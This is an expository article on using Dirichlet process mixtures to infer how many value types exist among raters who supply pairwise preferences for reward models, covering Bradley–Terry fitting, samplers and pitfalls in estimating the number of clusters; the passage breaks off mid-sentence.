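# Dirichlet process mixtures for inferring how many value types exist among the raters of a reward model

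## Reward models and raters who disagree

A Dirichlet process mixture is a statistical model that sorts data into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. It can be used in training AI systems, where developers ask people, called raters, to choose between pairs of outputs and then fit a scoring function, the reward model, to those choices. Raters often disagree, and a Dirichlet process mixture can group them by what they seem to value and give a probability for each possible number of groups. The meaning of the number of groups depends on how developers derive rewards from choices and on why the raters disagree.

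### From choices to a reward

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model to them. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model has to generalise because raters see only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can produce.

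Most developers link rewards to choices through the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) is the reward of response A, a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

σ is the logistic function. Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the rewards' absolute level.

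The likelihood of a reward function is the probability it gives to the choices that raters actually made. If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor per comparison:

L(r) = ∏ σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Standard training looks for the r that maximizes this product. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that the analyst specifies before seeing any choices. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the data. Standard training returns one best reward function, while the posterior also shows how uncertain the answer is. The same calculation works for other unknowns, including the number of groups among the raters.

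### What pooling does

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones. Both groups have a reward gap of 2 between the two styles, so each rater picks their preferred style 88% of the time. Raters do disagree about length in practice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified disagreements in two preference datasets and found that verbosity contributed to 38% of cases in one and 44% in the other, more than any other cause.

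When we pool all the raters, the detailed answer wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58%, of comparisons. A single reward fitted to the pooled data reproduces this share exactly, with a gap between the two answers of log(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31. But this gap describes none of the raters, because it implies that they barely care about length when all of them care a good deal.

Training can then magnify the small gap. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to its probability before training times e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. With β = 10 and even odds at the start, a 60–40 split among the raters leads the model to give the larger group's preferred answer, the detailed one, about 96% of the time.

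When answers come in more than two lengths, pooling raters' preferences can favour an answer that hardly any of them want. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, and tuned a language model on their mixed choices. The tuned model produced medium-length sentences far more often than a model of either annotator would.

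Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain the pattern in *Distributional Preference Learning* by proving that a single Bradley–Terry reward with no limits on its form ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. A response that few people love can rank highly if it wins often and loses narrowly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common groups: one strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one mildly favours medium ones. The medium summary ranks first because it beats each rival in 50.3% of comparisons, even though its average reward across the groups is the lowest of the three.

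### Why one reward cannot fit a mixed population

In the example with two answers, one reward matched the pooled share exactly. Three answers are enough to break this, as a short proof by Shirali and colleagues shows. Take responses 1, 2 and 3, and multiply the choice probabilities around the circle in each direction. If one Bradley–Terry model generated the choices, then

P(1 ≻ 2) · P(2 ≻ 3) · P(3 ≻ 1) = P(1 ≻ 3) · P(3 ≻ 2) · P(2 ≻ 1).

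The two sides are equal because each probability has the form e^r(winner) / (e^r(winner) + e^r(loser)). Each response wins once on each side, so the numerators have the same product. Both sides compare the same three pairs, so the denominators do too.

Under a single Bradley-Terry reward function, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A have the same product as the probabilities of preferring A to C, C to B and B to A. This equality can fail when the probabilities are averaged over groups with different rewards. Shirali and colleagues suggest two equally common groups whose rewards for A, B and C are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). The average probabilities are 0.269, 0.194 and 0.917 in the first direction, with product 0.0478, and 0.083, 0.806 and 0.731 in the second, with product 0.0491. No single reward function can produce both products, however flexible it is and however much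 data it is trained on.

The discrepancy here is too small for a developer to notice, but it can be large. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider pooled choices in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability two thirds. Three equal groups with firm, rotated rankings (1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2) would produce exactly these probabilities. The two products are now 8/27 and 1/27. The best single reward scores all three responses equally and so predicts a probability of one half for every pair, although each rater has a clear ranking.

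Some mixtures are equivalent to a single Bradley–Terry model. If half the raters have rewards exactly opposite to the other half's, every pooled preference probability is 50%, and a constant reward fits perfectly. So a good fit by one reward is no evidence that the raters agree.

### The finite mixture

The obvious repair is to give each group its own reward function. A value type is a group of raters assumed to share one reward function, and a finite mixture contains K of them. Type k has a weight wₖ, its share of the population, and a reward function rₖ. Suppose rater i makes m comparisons and in the j-th chooses aᵢⱼ over bᵢⱼ. The likelihood of that rater's choices is

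p(choices of rater i) = Σₖ wₖ ∏ⱼ σ(rₖ(aᵢⱼ) − rₖ(bᵢⱼ)),

and the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of this expression over all n raters.

Putting the product inside the sum means that all m choices by one rater come from the same type, as in Wu and colleagues' model. If each rater makes only one comparison, no two choices share a rater, and on a single question the 60/40 population is indistinguishable from a uniform one with a gap of 0.31. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous forced choices identify the average preference on a question but not how much of the disagreement is lasting.

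Asking raters the same question twice distinguishes the 60/40 population from the uniform one. In the 60/40 population, two raters drawn at random disagree about 49% of the time, while one rater who answers the same question twice gives conflicting answers only 21% of the time. In the uniform population, both figures would be 49%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates is exactly half the variance between types in average response, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. A mixture model uses the same kind of signal across different questions, since a rater who chooses the short answer once will tend to choose it again.

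Given the weights and rewards, Bayes' rule yields each rater's probable type. For example, the short-answer type has a 0.092 probability of choosing short, short, detailed, and the detailed-answer type has a 0.013 probability. With type weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a rater who makes those choices has an 83% probability of being the short-answer type. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) uses this calculation for rankings and ratings in an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between computing the raters' probable types and re-estimating each type's weight and rewards. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes several variants.

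All of this assumes that K, the number of types, is fixed in advance. The EM procedure in *The Sign Estimator* (2025) requires the number of clusters as an input, and *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) leaves K for the developer to choose. The likelihood alone cannot determine K, because a mixture with one more type can always fit at least as well.

The usual workaround is to fit models with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters. Magidson (2018) reports that in consumer research, BIC often keeps falling as classes are added, and so selects more classes than anyone can easily interpret. Even when BIC selects a sensible number, the later analysis normally treats K as known. An analyst who doesn't independently know how many types exist must still commit to a number before fitting, and every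 estimate of weights, rewards and membership depends on that number.

### Three sources of disagreement

A mixture finds patterns in choices. It does not reveal where the patterns come from, and different values are only one possible origin.

Zhang and colleagues make the best empirical case for treating disagreement as a real difference between raters. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one of their datasets and 24% in the other. Most of the causes were differences in taste or in how raters read an ambiguous prompt, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of the disagreements, respectively. A preference for short responses is a value only in a weak sense, but it is stable enough for a reward function to capture.

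Raters also differ in skill and care. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a commitment parameter θ to the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability of choosing A over B becomes σ(θ(r(A) − r(B))). A rater with θ = 1 follows the standard model, and one with θ = 0 chooses at random. If everybody prefers detailed answers with a reward gap of 2, but some raters hurry and have θ = 0.25, those raters choose the detailed answer 62% of the time instead of 88%. A mixture without θ can fit this population with two types, with gaps of 2 and 0.5, and the analyst would then count two sets of values even though all the raters share the same one.

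Choice researchers outside AI know the problem well. Davis, Burton and Kragt warn that latent class models, which are finite mixtures for choice data, confound differences in preference with differences in error variance. In *Does Controlling for Scale Heterogeneity Better Explain Respondents’ Preference Segmentation*, a study of demand for health insurance, Karim, Craig and Poteet (2021) used completion time and time of day to model how randomly people chose. They still found four classes with different tastes, so distinct types can remain after this correction.

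A difference in values can also be mistaken for unreliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes one true preference per comparison and estimates how reliably each rater reports it. If the detailed answer is the true preference, a rater who likes short answers is treated as someone who is right 12% of the time. A model with separate value types can fit these choices equally well, but it would give the minority its own reward function, while the reliability model would discount or correct the minority's answers.

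Some raters may have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give an answer because the task demands one, especially on abstract or value-laden questions. In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, so the concern is greatest for the contested judgments where value types would be most interesting.

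Context is the remaining source. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. One of their examples is a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, part of which records judgments of helpfulness and part judgments of harmlessness. If different raters had worked on the two parts, a mixture could find two types that came from the raters' instructions. Context can also change for the same rater. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting and dislike the same caution in casual conversation. A model that gives each rater one fixed type cannot represent this, whereas Shen and colleagues let the weights of the types vary with the prompt.

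Better data collection can separate some of these cases. Asking the same question repeatedly exposes random answering, and letting raters abstain exposes missing preferences. Neither helps when raters consistently read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass any consistency test, and they would appear to belong to different value types.

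A "type" is an assumption that the analyst makes about people. Shirali and colleagues introduce types because learning a separate reward function for every individual is infeasible with finite data. Raters of the same type need only have made similar choices on the questions they answered, and may not share a culture or political outlook. The population may not contain distinct groups at all. If raters' preferences about length varied smoothly from one extreme to the other, a mixture with K = 4 would still divide them into four types, with boundaries that don't exist in the population.

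## How a Dirichlet process groups raters into types

A Dirichlet process mixture allows infinitely many possible types and infers from the raters' choices how many are used, so the number of types, K, does not have to be fixed in advance.

### The model

Neal (2000), in *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*, writes the general model in three lines. For raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, they become

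G ~ DP(α, G₀)

θᵢ ~ G, for each rater i

P(choices of rater i | θᵢ) = ∏ⱼ σ(r(aᵢⱼ; θᵢ) − r(bᵢⱼ; θᵢ)).

The sign "~" means "is a random draw from", and θᵢ is the list of parameters that determines rater i's reward function. The last line is the usual likelihood of one rater's choices. G describes which parameter lists occur in the population and how common each one is. G is unknown, so the top line gives it a Dirichlet process prior.

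A draw G from a Dirichlet process is itself a probability distribution. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) give the formal definition in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*. If the space of reward parameters is divided into any finite number of regions A₁, …, A_R, the shares of the population in those regions follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for shares that add up to 1, with parameters αG₀(A₁), …, αG₀(A_R). On average, a region's share equals its probability under the base distribution G₀. For example, if G₀ gives probability one half to rewards that favour detailed answers, then on average half the population favours detailed answers. The share in a single draw varies around one half, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points when α = 1 and 5 points when α = 100.

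As Arora and colleagues point out, G is discrete even when G₀ is smooth. It puts all its probability on separate points, so independent draws from it can repeat, and two raters who land on the same point have identical reward functions. According to *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022), any two raters share a point with prior probability 1/(1 + α), which is one half when α = 1 and one tenth when α = 9. If each θᵢ were instead drawn directly from a smooth G₀, such as a normal distribution, no two raters would have the same parameters and the model would contain no types.

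Requiring raters of the same type to have exactly the same parameters is a strong assumption. If two people both like short answers, but one likes them slightly more, they must either have the same parameters or count as different types.

### Breaking a stick

The statistician Sethuraman found a construction that makes the discreteness visible, and *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) sets it out. Start with a stick of length 1, which stands for the whole population. Break off a random fraction v₁ and let that piece be the weight of component 1. Break a fraction v₂ off the remainder for component 2, and carry on without end. Each fraction is an independent draw from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α). The weight of component k is therefore

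wₖ = vₖ (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₖ₋₁).

Each component also gets its own reward parameters θ*ₖ, drawn independently from G₀. G is the distribution that gives θ*₁ probability w₁, θ*₂ probability w₂, and so on.

If the first three breaks take 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25 of the remaining stick, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for all later components. When α = 1, the average weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A large α makes the breaks small and spreads the population over many components.

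The mixture has infinitely many components, but a finite dataset uses only finitely many of them, as *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The n raters can occupy at most n components, and they usually occupy far fewer because most raters fall into the components with large weights. K is the number of occupied components, or clusters. The model therefore assumes that the population contains infinitely many types, and K counts those that appear among these n raters. K tends to rise as more raters are added, in proportion to the logarithm of n under the prior.

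### The Chinese restaurant process

An endless list of weights is awkward to compute with. Averaging over all possible G removes it and leaves a rule for placing raters one at a time, which Jain and Neal (2007), in *Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, state as follows. When i − 1 raters already have places, rater i

- joins cluster k with probability nₖ / (i − 1 + α), where nₖ is the number of raters already in it;
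- opens a new cluster with probability α / (i − 1 + α).

Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, after an analogy in which customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty one. In the model, each new table gets a reward function drawn from G₀.

Neal derives the same rule from a finite mixture of L components whose weights have a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to α/L. Rater i joins a component that has nₖ members with probability (nₖ + α/L) / (i − 1 + α). As L grows, α/L becomes negligible next to nₖ for the occupied components, but there are so many empty components that their combined probability approaches α / (i − 1 + α). A Dirichlet process mixture is therefore the limit of a finite mixture with this prior as the number of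 components grows.

Four raters are few enough to work through by hand. Let α = 1. Rater 1 opens a cluster. Rater 2 joins it with probability 1/2; suppose that happens. Rater 3 joins the pair with probability 2/3 and opens a new cluster with probability 1/3; suppose rater 3 opens one. Rater 4 joins the pair with probability 2/4, joins rater 3 with probability 1/4, or sits alone with probability 1/4. If rater 4 joins the pair, the grouping is {1, 2, 4} and {3}, and its probability is

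1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

If the raters arrive in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, the same grouping again has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. The order of arrival never affects the probability of a grouping. Ascolani and colleagues give the general formula, which depends only on the cluster sizes:

P(grouping) = α^K ∏ₖ (nₖ − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)].

With four raters and α = 1 the denominator is 24, and the fifteen possible groupings have these probabilities:

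| Cluster sizes | Number of groupings | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6/24 | 6/24 |
| 3, 1 | 4 | 2/24 | 8/24 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 1/24 | 3/24 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 1/24 | 6/24 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/24 | 1/24 |

Before any rater has made a choice, the prior gives one cluster a probability of 25%, two clusters 46%, three 25% and four 4%. It also favours uneven sizes. Any particular 3–1 split is twice as probable as any particular 2–2 split, because a new rater is more likely to join a larger cluster. The prior therefore doesn't match the beliefs of an analyst who expects several value types of similar size.

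### Raters or single comparisons

The model above assigns whole raters to clusters. Abbasnejad (2017), in *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning*, does the same with users who make pairwise choices, and calls the clusters communities. *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* (2018) groups people who rank several items, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

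Other models cluster units smaller than a rater. Shen and colleagues give each preference pair its own latent type. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, put a Dirichlet process prior on the weights of a Bradley–Terry mixture and draw a component separately for each comparison. Their subjects are mostly language models that answer the same questions many times, and they want to know whether one model's choices combine several orderings. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They cluster trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) without knowing which agent produced which.

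The meaning of K depends on whether the model clusters raters or comparisons. In the earlier example of a 60/40 population with reward gaps of 2, one rater chose short, short, detailed. If the model clusters raters, all three choices belong to one type. If it clusters comparisons, each choice of a short answer has an 83% probability of belonging to the short-answer type, while the detailed choice has a 92% probability of belonging to the other. The same person then counts towards both types, so K is the number of patterns in choices and is little evidence of how many kinds of people there are. The same α also implies more clusters under the prior, because with 200 raters making 50 comparisons each, the restaurant seats 10,000 customers instead of 200.

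### The assignment rule

Suppose every rater except rater i already has a cluster, and each cluster has a reward function rₖ. Since order is irrelevant, we can treat rater i as the last to arrive. Bayes' rule then multiplies the restaurant process's probability for each option (joining an existing cluster or starting a new one) by the probability of rater i's choices under that option.

For an existing cluster, the second factor is the likelihood of the choices under rₖ. A new cluster has no reward function yet, so the second factor is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihood over all reward functions that G₀ allows. The denominator n − 1 + α is common to every option and cancels. This leaves

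weight of cluster k = (number of other members) × ∏ⱼ σ(rₖ(aᵢⱼ) − rₖ(bᵢⱼ))

weight of a new cluster = α × ∫ ∏ⱼ σ(r(aᵢⱼ; θ) − r(bᵢⱼ; θ)) dG₀(θ).

Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities.

Suppose the detailed-answer cluster has six other members and the short-answer cluster has three, α = 1, and G₀ draws the reward gap from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For the rater who chose short, short, detailed, the likelihood is 0.0125 under the detailed-answer cluster and 0.0925 under the short-answer cluster. The marginal likelihood for a new cluster, by numerical integration, is 0.076. The weights are therefore 6 × 0.0125 = 0.075 for the detailed-answer cluster, 3 × 0.0925 = 0.277 for the short-answer cluster and 1 × 0.076 for a new one. The rater joins the short-answer cluster with probability 65%, and the other two options have a probability of about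 18% each.

Suppose the rater instead makes 30 choices in the same proportion, 20 short and 10 detailed. Ten detailed choices are very improbable under a reward gap of 2, and the rater looks like someone with a mild preference for short answers. The probability of a new cluster rises to about 87%. K grows when no existing reward explains a rater's choices as well as an average draw from G₀ does.

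The EM procedure in *The Sign Estimator* also moves whole users between clusters, but it assigns each user to whichever of its fixed K clusters fits best, regardless of cluster size.

Applying the same reasoning to all raters at once gives the posterior over groupings:

P(grouping | choices) ∝ α^K ∏ₖ (nₖ − 1)! Mₖ,

where Mₖ is the marginal likelihood of all the choices made in cluster k, given that its members share one reward function. Splitting a cluster lets each part have a better-fitting reward. The cost is that the model must average over G₀ twice instead of once, and most rewards under G₀ fit badly. The posterior probability that K = 3 is the sum of this expression over all groupings with three clusters, divided by the sum over all groupings. Four raters have only 15 groupings, but 20 raters have more than 51 trillion, so nobody computes these sums directly.

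### Predicting a new rater

The restaurant process also applies to raters who have not yet made any choices. Given a grouping of n raters, the next rater belongs to cluster k with probability nₖ/(α + n) and to a type not yet seen in the data with probability α/(α + n). Choi and Kim give the same formula for a new trajectory.

With seven raters in the detailed-answer cluster, three in the short-answer cluster and α = 1, the new rater has a 1 in 11 chance of being of an unseen type. The probability that this rater prefers a detailed answer is

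7/11 × 0.88 + 3/11 × 0.12 + 1/11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64,

where 0.5 is the average over G₀, which favours neither style. A finite mixture with two types has no third term and must treat every newcomer as one of the types already found.

As the new rater makes choices, the assignment rule updates these probabilities. For the unseen type, Choi and Kim use a shortcut. They find the single most probable reward function given the prior and the new trajectory, and use its likelihood in place of the average over G₀. This avoids running the sampler again, but a single well-fitting reward function will have a higher likelihood than the average, so the shortcut may overestimate the probability of a new type.

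### Sampling one rater at a time

The integral in the assignment rule is the main obstacle to fitting. It can be computed exactly when the prior is conjugate to the likelihood, but a normal prior on reward parameters is not conjugate to a product of logistic functions. Jain and Neal warn against choosing a prior merely for conjugacy, since such a prior can express assumptions that make no sense.

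Models of rankings over a fixed set of items can avoid this problem. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) gives each block of items its own strength and adds auxiliary random variables that restore conjugacy, so the strengths can be integrated out. This method does not carry over directly to a reward model, which has to score responses that no rater has seen and therefore needs a function of the response's features.

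The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one grouping to another and, in the long run, visits each with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. Neal explains why the chain settles on the wrong distribution, however long it runs, if it applies the assignment rule to each rater in turn and replaces the integral with the average likelihood over a few draws from G₀. The rewards that suit a given rater often occupy a small part of G₀, so a few draws may miss them entirely, and new clusters open too rarely. When a cluster does open with a reward that fits, the rater's next update replaces that reward with fresh draws, so the cluster soon disappears.

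Neal's Algorithm 8 corrects the error by remembering the reward of a rater who is alone. Each pass, or sweep, goes as follows:

1. Take rater i out of their cluster and draw h candidate rewards from G₀. If rater i was alone, keep the old cluster's reward as one of the candidates and draw only h − 1 others.
2. Give each occupied cluster a weight equal to its number of members times the likelihood of rater i's choices. Give each candidate a weight of α/h times that likelihood.
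3. Choose one option at random in proportion to the weights, and discard the unused candidates.
4. When every rater has had a turn, update each cluster's reward in light of all its members' choices.

The chain has the correct long-run distribution for any number of candidates h, even h = 1, but using more candidates makes successive samples less correlated. In Neal's test on nine data points, correlation between successive values of K cut the effective number of samples by a factor of 5.2 with one candidate, 3.7 with two and 2.0 with thirty. But each sweep took nearly five times as long with thirty candidates as with one.

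A Metropolis–Hastings scheme, which Choi and Kim use, avoids comparing all the clusters. It proposes a cluster for rater i from the restaurant process alone and, if the proposal is a new cluster, draws its reward from G₀. The move goes through with probability

min(1, likelihood under the proposed reward / likelihood under the current reward).

The sampler would always accept a proposal to move the rater who chose short, short, detailed from the detailed-answer cluster to the short-answer cluster, and would accept the reverse move 14% of the time. But with α = 1 and 100 raters, only one proposal in a hundred would move a rater to a new cluster.

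Both schemes also need a way to update the clusters' rewards. Choi and Kim take a small step in the direction that raises the posterior probability, add random noise, and accept or reject the result using a similar ratio. They add the noise to explore the plausible rewards, not just find the most probable one.

Abbasnejad models each community's reward as a utility function drawn from a Gaussian process, a flexible prior over functions, and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. The membership step then averages a user's likelihood over that distribution instead of relying on one sampled reward. The method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of users, whereas the time for a single Gaussian process over all users and items grows with the cube of that number.

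### Moving several raters at once

A sampler that moves one rater at a time can get stuck. If one cluster contains two real types, separating them requires one rater to start a new cluster and others to join it one by one, and the intermediate groupings may all be improbable. Split–merge moves skip these groupings. In Jain and Neal's version, the sampler picks two raters at random. If they share a cluster, it proposes a split that puts them on opposite sides. It assigns the other members to random sides, then sorts them through a few rounds of reassignment before deciding whether to accept the whole move. If the two raters are in different clusters, it proposes merging those clusters.

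Jain and Neal compared the methods on six body measurements of 74 beetles from three species. They started with every beetle in one cluster. Algorithm 8 with three candidates still had all the beetles in one cluster after 5,000 iterations, while the split–merge sampler found three clusters within 20. With a G₀ closer to the data, Algorithm 8 found the three species almost at once but later got stuck in an improbable two-cluster grouping. It did better when each beetle started in its own cluster.

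An analyst who saw only the 5,000 iterations with K = 1 could easily have taken them for strong evidence of a single species. Raters, unlike the beetles, have no known labels to check the result against. An easy precaution is to run the sampler twice, starting once with all raters in one group and once with each rater in a separate group. The two runs should end with similar values of K.

Split–merge moves need some adaptation for Bradley–Terry rewards. Jain and Neal's method requires that each parameter can be sampled exactly while the others are held fixed. A logistic likelihood with a normal G₀ does not allow this unless the analyst adds auxiliary variables.

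### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. Abbasnejad shows that this is equivalent to maximising a lower bound on the probability of the data. A computer cannot store infinitely many components, so the analyst stops after breaking the stick T times and gives the remainder to the last component.

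K then cannot exceed T. On average, twenty breaks leave about a millionth of the stick when α = 1, so the limit is harmless, but they leave 15% when α = 10. The approximation also tends to concentrate on one plausible grouping and leave out others, which makes K look more certain than it is.

Truncation is also useful outside variational methods. Chawla and colleagues truncate the stick-breaking process and then fit the model with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the gradient of the posterior. Four of their 29 fits showed signs that the sampler had not converged.

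### Linear reward heads

Each sweep evaluates many reward functions, so retraining a language model for every cluster would be hopelessly slow. A practical alternative keeps the language model frozen and uses it only to turn a prompt x and a response y into a list of features φ(x, y). The reward is then a weighted sum,

r(x, y; θ) = θ · φ(x, y),

which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also assumes for its human types. This weighted sum is the linear reward head. Each cluster has its own θ, and all of them share the features.

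The difference between two rewards is θ · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)), so the analyst can compute the feature difference once for each comparison and store it. With 1,000 raters making 20 comparisons each, five clusters, three candidates and 4,096 features, one sweep of assignments requires about 650 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in around a second or less.

The model can only find types that differ in ways the features capture. If φ carries no information about political slant, for example, raters who disagree about slant will look like noisy members of the same type.

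### How computation can distort K

New clusters are hard to open when there are thousands of features. If G₀ is a normal distribution over 4,096 weights, a random draw is almost perpendicular to the weights that would suit any particular rater, so it predicts that rater's choices about as well as chance.

As a simplified example, suppose a rater makes 20 comparisons on pairs that differ in unrelated features, and every draw from G₀ gives each pair a reward gap of 2 in a random direction. The exact marginal likelihood, which is the average likelihood over these draws, is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. But a typical draw predicts ten choices correctly and ten incorrectly, so its likelihood is 0.88¹⁰ × 0.12¹⁰, less than two in ten billion. More than 90% of the average comes from the 0.6% of draws that predict at least 16 choices correctly.

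Suppose the only existing cluster has ten other members and fits this rater badly, giving each choice a probability of 40%. With α = 1, the exact assignment rule would open a new cluster 90% of the time, but with typical candidates the sampler does so less than 0.2% of the time. Three candidates per sweep will include a good one about once in 56 sweeps, which is tolerable. With 100 comparisons, fewer than one draw in a billion gets 80 choices right, so the wait is too long to be practical. Algorithm 8 is still correct in the limit, but a run that starts with too few clusters will report too few.

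One remedy is to reduce the number of parameters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user by weights on a small set of base reward functions that all users share, and a clustering model could use those weights as θ. Another remedy is to start with every rater in a separate cluster, so that each cluster's reward can adapt to its rater's choices and a good fit doesn't depend on a lucky draw. Split–merge moves help up to a point, but Jain and Neal suspect that they may fail in hundreds of dimensions, because a proposed merger would rarely produce plausible parameter values.

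A strange value of K can come from the posterior itself, even when the sampler works correctly. *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering* (Chandra, Canale and Dunson, 2020) studies what happens when the number of measurements per subject grows while the number of subjects stays the same. Under certain conditions, the exact posterior puts all subjects in one cluster or each subject in a separate cluster, whatever the true groups are. For normal distributions, giving each cluster its own covariance matrix leads to a single cluster, while using the same matrix for all clusters leads to one cluster per subject. Changing the prior on groupings does not prevent either result.

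*Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no data, which are closer to pairwise choices. Both works avoid the problem by clustering a small number of hidden variables instead of the raw measurements. A reward head with few parameters is similar, but that doesn't prove the same guarantees hold for it.

Short runs can make the inferred K too high or too low. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, generated 20 trajectories from two reward functions. Their runs of 300 sweeps ended with three or four clusters for every α between 1 and 10, whereas their main run of 500 sweeps ended with the correct two. They attribute the extra clusters to the shorter runs, but the main run had already reached two clusters by about sweep 250, so chance differences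 between runs probably also contributed. Abbasnejad reports the distribution of the number of communities after only 15 iterations on two datasets and 36 on a third, which makes it hard to check for either problem.

Parallel computing added a different error. Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among several processors and combined the results after each sweep, treating two clusters as the same only if their reward weights agreed to within a millionth. Small random updates made copies of the same cluster differ by more than that. With 16 processors, K rose to between 16 and 18. The reward estimates were about as accurate as before, so checking only the rewards would have missed the error.

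### Summarising the groupings

A finished run produces thousands of sampled groupings. Their cluster labels are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one sample may be cluster 2 in the next. Averaging "the reward of cluster 1" over samples would mix different types. As Neal notes, the labels only show which observations share a cluster.

Useful summaries depend only on how each posterior sample groups the raters and what reward it assigns to each group. The share of samples with a given value of K estimates that value's posterior probability. The share of samples that place two raters in the same cluster estimates the probability that they have the same type. To estimate a single rater's reward, the analyst can average the reward of that rater's cluster across samples.

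Suppose we draw ten posterior samples of how four raters are grouped. Five have the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, three have {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, and two put all four raters together. The estimated posterior probabilities of one, two and three clusters are then 20%, 50% and 30%. Raters 1 and 2 are together in every sample, raters 3 and 4 in 70%, and raters 1 and 3 in 20%. The data are therefore informative about whether raters 1 and 2 share a type, even though the number of clusters, K, is uncertain.

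A developer who needs a single grouping commonly chooses the one that differs least, on average, from the sampled groupings. The difference between two groupings is the number of pairs of raters that one puts together and the other keeps apart. The grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4} differs from the ten samples by 1.1 pairs on average, compared with 1.5 when raters 3 and 4 are separate and 3.5 when all the raters are together. In larger examples, the grouping chosen this way may not have the most probable number of clusters, K.

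K also gives a cluster with one member the same importance as a cluster with hundreds. Chawla and colleagues instead report an effective number of components,

exp(−Σₖ wₖ log wₖ),

which equals K when all K weights are equal and falls as they become uneven. Weights of 50%, 49% and 1% give an effective number of 2.1, where a plain count gives three. A developer who has to decide whether to train a third reward function would want to know both figures.

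## What the concentration parameter assumes about the number of types

The concentration parameter α is a single positive number that governs both how many types to expect among the raters and how unequal in size those types are likely to be. An analyst who sets α makes assumptions about both before seeing any of the raters' choices.

### The expected number of clusters

In the Chinese restaurant process, rater i opens a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1), however the earlier raters have grouped themselves. Exactly one rater opens each cluster, so the expected number of clusters is the sum of these probabilities:

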